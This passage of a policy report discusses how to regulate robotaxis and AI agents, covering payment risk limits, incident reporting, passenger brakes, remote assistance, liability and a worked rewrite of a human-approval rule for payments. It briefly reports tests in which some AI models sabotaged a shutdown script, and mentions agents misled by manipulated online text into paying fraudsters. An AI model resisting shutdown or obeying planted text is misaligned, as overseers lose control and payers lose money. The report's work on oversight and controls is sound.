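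For payments, it makes more sense to limit the money at risk, meaning what the agent has paid out and nobody has yet checked. The company could lose that much before noticing a fault. If an agent pays out €40,000 a day and the company checks its accounts every five working days, up to €200,000 is at risk. To meet a limit of €100,000, the company could check more often or give the agent less to do, whichever was cheaper.

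When an agent decides who gets a job, a loan or a medicine, money is a poor measure, and the regulator could instead limit the number of people affected. Copies of an agent usually run on the same model, so a fault in one is probably in all of them, just as Zoox's smoke problem affected all 105 of its vehicles. A limit of 1,000 people would keep such a fault from affecting more than that number before someone found it. Any one of those people could still be badly harmed, so the permit would also need to exclude the most dangerous decisions, as Utah's pilot does.

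Any of these limits could rise as evidence accumulates, as Zoox's permissions can. Suppose that checkers have found no errors in *n* independent actions, and that the regulator is willing to risk about *k* errors in the next stage. The highest plausible error rate is then about 3/*n*, so the next stage could include up to *N* actions, where:

*N* = *kn*/3

With 300 clean actions and a tolerance of ten errors, the agent could take 1,000 more. If checkers found no errors in those, the total would be 1,300 clean actions, and the next stage could include about 4,300. After a major update, the agent should return to an earlier stage, because the evidence came from the old version. The formula treats all errors as equally serious, so a regulator would need a much lower tolerance for prescriptions than for stationery orders.

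### What companies must report about AI incidents

A regulator needs to hear about failures to raise or lower a limit sensibly. Three recent laws require AI incident reports, but all focus on severe harm. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful models. The EU's rule applies to providers of high-risk systems and depends on the high-risk provisions that lawmakers have delayed.

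| Law | Main events to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure disruption or widespread breaches |
| California Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from a stolen model or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
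| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours |

Suppose an agent pays €50,000 to a fraudster who sent a forged invoice. None of the three laws would normally require a report, because paying suppliers is not a high-risk use and nobody was hurt. If the agent also emailed the fraudster a file of customers' personal details, the company might have to tell its data protection authority within 72 hours under the GDPR. The leak would trigger that duty even if a clerk had sent the file.

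Zoox, by contrast, had to report a vehicle that needed help after two minutes in a traffic lane, even if nobody was hurt. Small failures like this are far more common than disasters, so they can reveal a weakness sooner. A trial permit for a payment agent could similarly require monthly figures for reversed payments, payments that a control blocked, and times when a person had to step in. It should also require the total number of payments, which is needed to calculate rates.

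Companies will object to the reporting work, as they did with AV STEP. But an agent's software can record most of these events automatically. The regulator can also drop any category of report that never leads to follow-up, as NHTSA did with some of its crash reports after four years.

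## Deciding who can stop the system and who answers for it

A driver can stop a car and usually pays the fine for a traffic violation. When nobody drives, a regulator has to reassign both responsibilities, which can go to different people or companies. NHTSA's brake proposal covers only part of the responsibility for stopping the car.

### A brake within the passenger's reach

The proposal's requirement for on-board braking would still allow a remote worker a backup stop command. But a car that loses its data connection in a tunnel must be able to brake by itself. AAMVA, the administrators' association, supports this requirement, although it opposes removing manual brakes.

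NHTSA has not decided how much control a passenger should have over stopping the car. The agency expects manufacturers to give passengers some way to tell the car to stop, but thinks the method will probably vary, according to a passage quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes Will Turn Us All Into Nervous Passengers*. In a footnote, it takes no position on how the car should respond. According to Sidley, NHTSA will rely on its authority over defects for now and return to the question in its standards for automated driving. The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash ‘Innovation’ by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals* objects that an agency removing the brake pedal should decide at the same time what replaces it.

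AAMVA raised a similar objection in August 2026. It asked NHTSA to set concrete requirements for how the passenger's stop and the on-board brakes work together before letting anyone remove manual controls. It also wants passengers and first responders to still have manual brakes, which would override other commands in an emergency.

NHTSA argues that a manual control is itself a hazard because of "intentional or unintentional misuse by a vehicle passenger." A child might press a pedal out of curiosity, or a suitcase might slide onto it on a motorway. In an ordinary car, the person within reach of the brake is a licensed driver watching the road, but a robotaxi passenger may be unlicensed, inattentive or drunk, since people often take taxis when they have been drinking.

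The two sides worry about different failures. A pedal connected directly to the brakes works even if the driving software has crashed, but it stops the car wherever it is. A button that sends the software a request lets it choose a safer place to stop, but doesn't work if the software has failed. Railways have faced the same problem. On many modern trains, the passenger alarm alerts the driver, who can delay braking until the train is out of a tunnel, but a robotaxi has no driver to make that choice.

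An industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, acknowledged that companies did not agree on how much control to give passengers, but recommended giving them some (AVSC, 2020). WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* describes the two features the consortium suggested, an emergency stop and an emergency call. The stop brings the car to a controlled halt, after which the company's staff may restart it. The call reaches those staff, who can reroute the car or have it pull over. The call is slower, and either feature may fail if the main computer does. NHTSA could close that gap without requiring a pedal by testing whether the car slows at a passenger's request when its main driving computer is switched off.

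First responders may need to have a robotaxi moved as well as stopped. If it is already blocking an ambulance, a brake pedal will not clear the way. NHTSA's (2025) demonstration permit for Zoox required a vehicle that staff could move out of the way and staff available to go to it, but the ambulance would still have to wait for them to arrive.

The Transportation Trades Department, the union federation that wants the brake proposal withdrawn, would keep a trained person aboard some vehicles. It maintains that some services, including public transport, will always need commercial operators. On a bus, that person could stop the vehicle and help a passenger who falls. Requiring one in a robotaxi would remove much of the commercial reason for the service.

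### Help from a distance

Most driverless cars already depend on people who are not in them. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle advice or information, such as confirming that it may go around a parked lorry, while the software continues to steer and brake. Remote driving means controlling the vehicle's movement in real time. Zoox's permit allowed trained staff to give remote assistance but limited remote driving to short tasks such as recovering or repositioning a vehicle.

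Nearly all of the seven companies covered in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) stressed that their remote staff only advise, although Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 mph. All seven refused to disclose how often staff intervene, so the public cannot tell whether a robotaxi needs help once a week or several times an hour.

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), or about one for every 43 cars. The company said in a statement quoted in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) that assistants "are not passively monitoring" cars to spot when one needs help. Instead, the car sends a request when its software is uncertain, so a danger the software fails to recognise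 would not trigger one.

Zoox's permit was stricter, requiring an assistant to be attentive at all times and ready to make each vehicle stop, remain stopped or pull over. That assistant is a human on the loop, while Waymo's assistants are closer to a help desk. A person responsible for 43 moving cars could hardly meet Zoox's requirement.

Remote assistants who can handle the usual number of requests can also be overwhelmed when many cars need help at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars were able to treat the junctions as four-way stops, but some requested confirmation from the assistants first. Waymo said afterwards that the surge of requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion.

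The companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But his report cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a human assistant, who was meant to be a check on the software.

Markey also worries about latency, the delay in communication between the car and the person helping it. Motional reported that information takes 300 milliseconds to reach its staff and a reply takes 80 to get back. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 5.3 metres during that round trip, not counting the time the person needs to react. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a comparable limit for remote advice. A car that has stopped until someone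 confirms whether a lane is closed can probably tolerate a much longer delay.

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines. Their average one-way delay was 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for those in the United States. They need a local driving licence but not an American one. AAMVA wants anyone who manages a vehicle's functions remotely to hold suitable driving credentials, wherever they work.

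Carrier Management reports that NHTSA's July 2026 exemption for Zoox requires all remote operators to be in the United States. Location is a rough proxy for connection speed and driving knowledge, since a worker in Arizona can have a slow connection and one in Manila could pass an American driving test. The requirement does put the staff within reach of American courts and regulators. But it will change little in practice, because only Waymo, of the seven companies Markey questioned, used overseas staff, and its cars have steering wheels and so need no exemption.

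### Who answers for a car with no driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a driverless Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They didn't issue a ticket because California's procedure for moving violations required a driver to receive it. The state had already passed Assembly Bill 1777 to fix this, and the law took effect in July 2026. An officer can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

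The notice does not impose a fine, but the department can restrict or suspend the company's permit, as it did with Cruise in October 2023. That threat is probably a better incentive than a ticket, since a few hundred dollars is too little to matter to a company with thousands of cars. Texas took a simpler approach in 2017 by treating the owner of the automated driving system as the operator under traffic law. Police there can write an ordinary ticket, but the state has to rely on other powers if the same mistake keeps happening.

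Britain designed its system around the company from the start. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The entity must be of good repute and good financial standing, and be named in a public register. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator, which could be the same company, can have separate responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. If the Act applied to the Zoox that drove into smoke, the entity would answer for the software's failure to recognise the smoke, and the operator for how long the car stayed there.

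Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation after a single traffic infraction. They can suspend it on suspicion while they investigate, and the suspension can take effect as soon as they issue the notice. They can also order a company to compensate people, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance", according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

The Act protects the human as well. Some cars will have a "user-in-charge", who sits where they could take control but is not driving. With some exceptions, that person commits no offence arising from how the car drives itself. To hand over control, the car must give a warning the person can perceive, allow them enough time to prepare, and deal safely with the situation if they don't respond. Much of this is untested because the government is still writing the detailed regulations and aims to implement the Act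 fully in 2027 (Carrilho, 2026).

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving created a new role, the *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor. The law requires one for each vehicle and defines the supervisor as a natural person. An ordinance reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, a website on German traffic law, adds requirements for the supervisor, the manufacturer and the keeper, who is roughly the vehicle's owner. The keeper remains liable for damage even without being at fault, and must insure the supervisor too.

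Legislators therefore required a human supervisor for vehicles that they knew would drive themselves. This may be partly because the international road traffic convention still required every vehicle to have a driver in 2021. The supervisor's role differs from a driver's, since the vehicle must be able to drive without constant supervision. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and wait for the supervisor to approve it. It must also refuse a manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. The supervisor can switch off the driving function and must contact the passengers when the vehicle has stopped itself.

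The law defines the human's role more carefully than a general duty to supervise would. It reserves one kind of decision for a human, specifies what information the vehicle must provide, and protects the public if the human makes a mistake. In the school bus case, a vehicle that complied with the law would not have followed the mistaken advice if doing so endangered the children.

No published evaluation seems to have measured whether the supervisors make good decisions. The law required the transport ministry to evaluate the new rules after 2023. TÜV-Verband's *Evaluierung der AFGBV* (2026), a lobbying entry by the association of German inspection companies, presents a simulation project for checking test drives when authorities approve an operating area. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), from the digital industry's association, asks for less paperwork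 and a more practical reading of the duty to clear a stopped vehicle from the road immediately. Both raise concerns about cost and procedure. Judging the supervisor's role would require counting how many bad manoeuvres supervisors reject and how many they approve.

| Model | Who answers for the driving | Who can intervene | After a traffic violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The authorised self-driving entity | A licensed operator, or a user-in-charge after a warning | Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
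| Germany | Mainly the keeper and manufacturer; the supervisor for their own duties | The technical supervisor | Depends on whose duty was breached |
| California | The manufacturer | Remote staff | Police notify the manufacturer, and the state can restrict its permit |
| Texas | The owner of the driving system | Remote staff | Police can ticket the owner |

All four put most of the responsibility on a company or owner. Only Germany requires that a human make a particular kind of decision.

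### Stopping an AI agent

Lawmakers can separate the same two jobs for AI agents, approving actions and stopping the agent. If the person overseeing the agent is asleep, an agent that needs approval for each action waits, while one that the person can only stop carries on.

"Stopping" an agent can mean halting it, suspending it or reversing its actions. Suppose an agent that pays suppliers starts sending money to a fraudster. Halting the agent ends what it is doing now. Suspending it removes its authority to act, for instance by having the bank reject its credentials, so that it cannot start again until someone restores that authority. Reversing its actions means getting the money back, which a company may be unable to do even if it is good at halting the agent.

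The control also has to work without the agent's cooperation. In tests that the research group Palisade published in 2025, some AI models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down, occasionally even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. A bank can block an agent's access by rejecting its credentials, whether or not the agent complies.

Stopping an agent does not help once it has done something that cannot be undone. An agent can publish a customer list or delete the only backup in less than a second. Under European rules, an instant bank transfer reaches the payee within ten seconds, and after that the sender often needs the payee's consent to recover the money, which a fraudster will not give. A person therefore has to approve such actions beforehand, or the system has to delay them long enough for someone to stop them.

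Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. An agent interrupted while changing a traveller's flight may have cancelled the old ticket but not yet bought the new one. A driverless car that stops in a live traffic lane also creates a danger, so engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a safer state, such as being parked at the roadside, and do not treat every stop as safe. Agents need an equivalent, so the person who designs the task has to decide which steps must finish together and what state the agent should leave things in if somebody interrupts it.

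An improvised attempt to stop a failing system can make the failure worse. In the days before 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers. When the code went live that morning, the eighth server began sending millions of unwanted orders. Knight had people watching and people with authority to act, but no tested procedure for stopping the system. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to malfunction too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

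Stopping a system is harder when many agents work together. If a retailer's agent orders goods from a supplier's agent, which books a lorry through a haulier's agent, the other two keep running when the first is halted. No single company has authority over all three. One remedy is to make delegated authority expire, so that the supplier's agent stops unless it receives a new confirmation every hour. This would contain a fault that lasts all day, but not one that does its damage in the first ten minutes.

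Copies of the same software can obstruct each other. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, mentions a ride in a Waymo that could not change lanes because the Waymo beside it did not make room, with more Waymos ahead and behind. Stopping any one of those cars would have made the jam worse, so somebody needed to be able to direct them as a group.

### Requiring a human whatever the error rate

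So far, this report has treated the human as a way to prevent harm, replaceable by anything that does it better. Some scholars would require a human for certain decisions even if software made fewer mistakes.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), argue that for judgment to be legitimate in a democracy, the people who judge others should themselves be liable to judgment. Jurors can imagine being on trial and might one day be, which is not true of software, however accurate its verdicts. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) raises a related concern, that public decisions lose legitimacy when the people bound by them can no longer understand how they are made or take part in making them.

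Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) considers an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Its programmers could not predict what it would do, its commander did not control it, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use such a weapon because nobody can justly answer for the deaths.

A third concerns the person affected by the decision. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), defend a right to challenge automated decisions, partly out of respect for that person's dignity. Someone refused a loan may want to explain that they missed payments while in hospital, and being heard matters to them even if the decision doesn't change.

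Aziz Huq disagrees in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He thinks a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would often serve people better, since human judgement is also opaque and biased. If a human wrongly rejects 5% of 10,000 deserving applicants and software wrongly rejects 3%, insisting on the human means 200 more people are wrongly rejected. Anyone who defends human decisions on principle has to justify those extra rejections.

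The three arguments also require different things of the human. The right to be heard can be satisfied after the decision, by an appeal to someone who can change it. Accountability requires somebody to answer for the outcome, but that can be a company, as in Britain, and the company need not approve each action. Sparrow's weapon is a harder case because a fine seems an inadequate response to a massacre. Only the argument from role reversal clearly requires a human to make the decision, and it applies much more to courts and benefits offices than to supplier payments, where nobody's dignity depends on a human approving the invoice.

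The strongest practical objection to naming a human operator is that a person with no real control only takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A nominal operator protects the company much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by taking the force of a crash.

A case like her example occurred in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The safety operator behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the operator's inattention, but also found that Uber supervised its operators inadequately and had no proper safety plan. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors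 decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The operator could have used the brake pedal, so the blame had some basis. But Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a machine that was usually right, which people are known to do badly, and only that person ended up in court. A clerk who approves hundreds of an agent's payments a day is in a similar position. The principled arguments do not support such a role, because an approver without time to read the file does not hear anyone's side, and blaming that approver lets the people who designed the process avoid answering for it.

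A law that requires a human can guard against this by making the company liable whether or not someone clicked "approve", as Britain does by holding the self-driving entity responsible and protecting the user-in-charge. It can also require that the person have the information, time and authority to refuse. California's privacy regulations already require the information and the authority, but not the time.

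## A worked rewrite of a rule that requires human approval

Suppose a law contains this clause: "A natural person shall approve each payment before the agent makes it." A firm that keeps the books of several hundred small businesses must obey it. The firm's agent makes about 2,000 payments a day to those businesses' suppliers, and the firm's employees approve each one. The clause is invented for illustration, as are all figures in this section for the firm, its payments and its controls.

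### What the clause costs and what it catches

An employee spends 40 seconds on each payment, so 2,000 payments take about 22 hours, which is full-time work for three people. The clause also sets an unstated speed limit, since three people working at that pace can approve at most 270 payments an hour.

The drafters then need to know how many bad payments the employees stop, so they have to define "bad". *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, a guide from the law firm Ashfords, describes agents that stay within a broad permission and still do something the user would not expect. An agent might pay a genuine invoice twice after misreading an update, or choose a fraudulent merchant because of manipulated text online. It might pay an invoice that matches the purchase order even though the buyer disputes the goods. Such payments can pass every authentication check,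 so "unauthorised" is too narrow a definition. The drafters settle on a payment to the wrong payee, for the wrong amount, or for a debt the client does not owe, though people will still argue about whether the client owes money for disputed goods.

A tester plants bad payments in the queue and finds that the employees catch 60% of them. If 0.5% of real payments are bad, there are ten bad payments a day, and the employees stop six and let four through.

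The 60% is invented, but people do approve fraudulent payments. The *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator* reports 126,000 claims between October 2024 and June 2025 in a British scheme that covers people whom fraudsters tricked into sending money. We can't calculate a catch rate from that number because it leaves out the frauds that people recognised in time.

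The replacement must do at least as well as the clause, so it may let through no more than four bad payments a day. NHTSA applies a similar test when it exempts a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that complies. The replacement need not stop all ten bad payments, even if the clause was meant to, because the clause never did. Requiring it to stop all ten would only keep a weaker control in place.

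Four bad payments a day is a ceiling, and the drafters have reason to aim well below it because their estimate of the employees' performance could be wrong. If the employees actually catch 85% of bad payments, only 1.5 a day get through now, and a replacement that let through four would be worse.

### A draft replacement

1. An agent may pay without individual approval only if a public register names a firm as responsible for its payments. That firm shall repay the client for any bad payment.
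2. An independent tester shall plant bad payments among real ones. The firm's controls shall miss no more than 5% of them, by number and by value, and shall hold no more than 2% of correct payments beyond one working day.
3. Software that the agent cannot alter shall block any payment to a payee the client has not accepted or above the client's limit for that payee, and shall hold any payment beyond 45 in any ten minutes.
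4. A natural person with the time, information and authority to refuse shall review the riskiest 5% of payments before the money leaves.
5. When the tester makes the agent produce a run of bad payments, the last shall leave no more than ten minutes after the first.
6. The firm shall repeat the tests after any major change to the agent or the controls. The regulator shall review this rule after three years, and individual approval shall apply again unless the regulator renews it.

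A cap of 45 payments in ten minutes, or 270 an hour, deliberately sets the speed limit that the employees had set by accident. Together with the ten-minute halt, the cap limits a runaway agent to about 45 bad payments before it stops.

The miss rate counts value as well as number because a control could catch nearly all the small errors and miss the big ones. Under the old clause, four bad payments a day of €300 each cost €1,200. If the new controls let through only one bad payment every two days, but the average amount is €3,000, the daily loss rises to €1,500.

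Can a firm meet the 5% limit? Let *B* be the number of bad payments a day, *a* the share that automatic checks stop, *r* the share of the remainder that the risk ranking sends to a reviewer, and *h* the share of those that the reviewer catches. The number that get through is:

*L* = *B*(1 − *a*)(1 − *rh*)

Suppose the automatic checks stop eight of the ten. The ranking puts 90% of the rest among the 100 payments for review, and the reviewer catches 85% of those. Then *L* = 10 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.85) = 0.47, so about one bad payment gets through every two days. Together, the controls catch just over 95% of bad payments.

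At 40 seconds each, reviewing 100 payments takes about 67 minutes. But at that pace the reviewer may still catch only 60% of the bad ones, as under the old clause, and 0.92 bad payments a day would get through. That is less than a quarter of what the old clause allowed, but the firm would still fail the test because its controls would miss 9% of all bad payments. The firm could give the reviewer more time. One full-time employee could spend more than four minutes on each payment, and the other two would still be free for different work.

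More time might not be enough. The bad payments that reach the reviewer are the ones software could not recognise, so they are probably harder to spot than average. But about one in 56 reviewed payments is now bad, up from one in 200, which may help the reviewer stay alert. Reasoning alone can't settle which effect is larger, which is a good reason to base the rule on a test.

Under the draft, nobody looks at the other 1,900 payments, so a new kind of fraud that the ranking rates as safe could continue for months. The firm could check 20 of them at random each day, which would take 13 minutes at the old pace. A regulator might want to make these checks compulsory.

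### Three rewrites that fail

The simplest rewrite deletes the clause without replacing it. That worked for the gear display because only the driver needed it. Here the employees were stopping six bad payments a day, so a drafter who proposes deletion should be able to say what will stop those six instead. A careful firm might keep its controls anyway, but a careless one could lawfully drop them and expose its clients to all ten bad payments.

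Another flawed change is to replace "a natural person" with "a natural person or system", which looks neutral between people and software. The agent is itself a system, so it could approve its own payments. A program that answers "yes" to everything could approve them too. Drafters can find this flaw by imagining the worst system that would comply. NHTSA avoided this problem in 2016, when it accepted Google's software as the driver but still wanted a way to verify that the car met each standard.

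Even a carefully built approval system may fail if the tricks that fool the agent also fool it. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, warns that fraudsters now need to fool only the AI that people ask for help.

The last rewrite requires the firm to screen every payment with version 4 of a particular monitoring program. The flaw can be hard to see because the program may work very well when the law takes effect. Suppose it catches 95% of bad payments at first, but only 70% two years later, after fraudsters learn what it overlooks. A rival product catches 98%, but a firm that switches to it breaks the law. The drafters can spot this problem in advance by asking what would happen to a firm that found something better. The 1995 brake standard had the same problem because it named a foot control.

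| Rule | The least a firm can do to comply | Bad payments let through per day (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Original clause | Have employees approve every payment | 4 |
| Draft replacement | Pass the tests and keep the limits, review and halt | About 0.5 |
| Clause deleted | Nothing | Up to 10 |
| "Person or system" | Run a program that approves everything | Up to 10 |
| Named program | Keep running version 4 | 0.5 at first, 3 after two years |

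### If one payment could ruin the payer

The argument so far has depended on averages. A firm that repays its clients can absorb one bad €300 payment every two days. Now suppose each client also makes ten payments a year that are large enough to ruin it, such as €150,000 for a machine when it has €200,000 in the bank.

Among 1,000 such clients there are 10,000 of these payments a year. If 0.5% are bad, that is 50 bad payments, and controls that catch 95% of them let through two or three. Each of those may put a client out of business. The responsible firm must repay the money, but repayment after six months does not help a client that could not pay its staff in the meantime.

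Individual approval makes more sense here. The firm gave it up because of the volume, and ten payments a year are few enough for someone to spend half an hour on each. That person has time, for example, to phone the supplier on a number already on file, which the 40-second reviewer did not. If this catches 90% of the bad payments that the other controls miss, the number getting through falls from 2.5 a year to one every four years. The approver is worth adding to the other controls but should not replace them, because even people this careful would let through five of the 50 bad payments on their own.

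The drafters would therefore add a seventh paragraph: "A natural person chosen by the client shall approve any payment that would bring the client's total for the day above one-tenth of its available money." The threshold is a share of the client's money because a payment that ruins one business may be routine for another. It applies to the day's total because an agent could otherwise send €150,000 in 75 payments of €2,000 without needing approval.

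### What payment authorities proposed in 2026

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) was working on much the same clause. Its *Mills Review*, published in July 2026, observes that the payments rules were written with "a human approver (not AI agents)" in view. It calls for consumers to be able to give an agent "bounded, revocable consent", and for firms to be able to check that authority in real time without asking the customer to authenticate again at each step. The question would then be whether a payment falls within a "valid, live and properly scoped delegation of authority".

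This corresponds to the draft's limits on payees and amounts but is better developed. The draft assumes whoever processes the payment can see those limits. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The Mills Review adds that Britain has no registry of agent operators, so a firm receiving a payment request cannot tell a genuine agent from an impersonator.

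The draft also omits any requirement to keep records. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, concludes from the review that firms will need to log the customer, the agent, the mandate in force at the time, the data the agent relied on and what the agent did. Once a client changes a payment limit, nobody can establish whether an earlier payment was within the old limit unless the old mandate was recorded.

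But an agent can stay within its mandate and still make a bad payment, such as paying an invoice twice. Neither consent nor a log would stop it. The review's six building blocks for agents in finance are data, identity, delegation, payments, liability and supervision, and none is a maximum rate of bad payments.

According to the review, a firm that cannot tell who would bear a loss caused by someone else's agent will probably insist on its own human confirmation at every step. Firms could therefore keep requiring approval even after lawmakers repealed the requirement. The draft removes much of the reason for this by naming a responsible firm.

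The British Treasury asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents in question 15 of its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), also published in July. It has already committed to begin revoking the legal requirements for strong customer authentication, the two-element check on the payer, so that the FCA can write rules based more on outcomes. It accepts that the technical standards behind the check reduced fraud, but cites a finding that they also caused "burdensome frictions". The draft likewise replaces a prescribed step with a measured result. What the FCA will measure is still undecided. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Linklaters' *UK to future proof payment services*.

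The consultation also describes a change that already lets firms delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster has tricked the payer and they need more time to contact the customer. As with the draft's review of the riskiest 5%, most payments go straight through and a few wait for a person. With a suspicion threshold, a firm need not hold 100 payments on a day when few look suspicious. However, a firm that has no suspicions won't review any payments, whereas a fixed share guarantees that a person reviews some.

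In November the FCA published expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company supplied the AI. Firms should also work out how to recognise an agent, what it may do, and whether to accept its payments. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) adds that the regulator thinks agents need clear limits. The draft goes further by making the responsible firm repay the client automatically.

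American law can leave the consumer with the loss. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), someone who gives an agent the credentials to make transfers is presumed to have authorised its payments, even those that go beyond what the person intended. Credit cards offer more protection because the buyer can dispute goods that did not arrive as agreed. Private schemes may fill part of the gap. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists an April launch by American Express that includes purchase protection for agents, the first from a card scheme.

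The European Union is staying closer to the original clause. Its planned Payment Services Regulation lets a merchant collect money without a fresh check on the customer if the merchant starts the payment under an earlier mandate. In *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, payments specialist Berryman (2026) argues that an agent's purchase does not qualify under this text when the customer asked for it. The customer triggered the payment, and the mandate is typically given to the agent, whereas the text requires an agreement with the merchant. Labelling the purchase as merchant-initiated in the payment message does not help, because the label records only the sender's description of the payment.

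A customer could still give a standing mandate to a particular merchant, with a check on the customer if the mandate is set up remotely with the payment provider involved. That suits an agent that reorders from the same wholesaler every week. A customer who wants an agent to buy from whichever shop is cheapest would have to authenticate each purchase unless another exemption applied. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted this text on 29 October by 27 votes to none (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*), but it was not yet law in early November.
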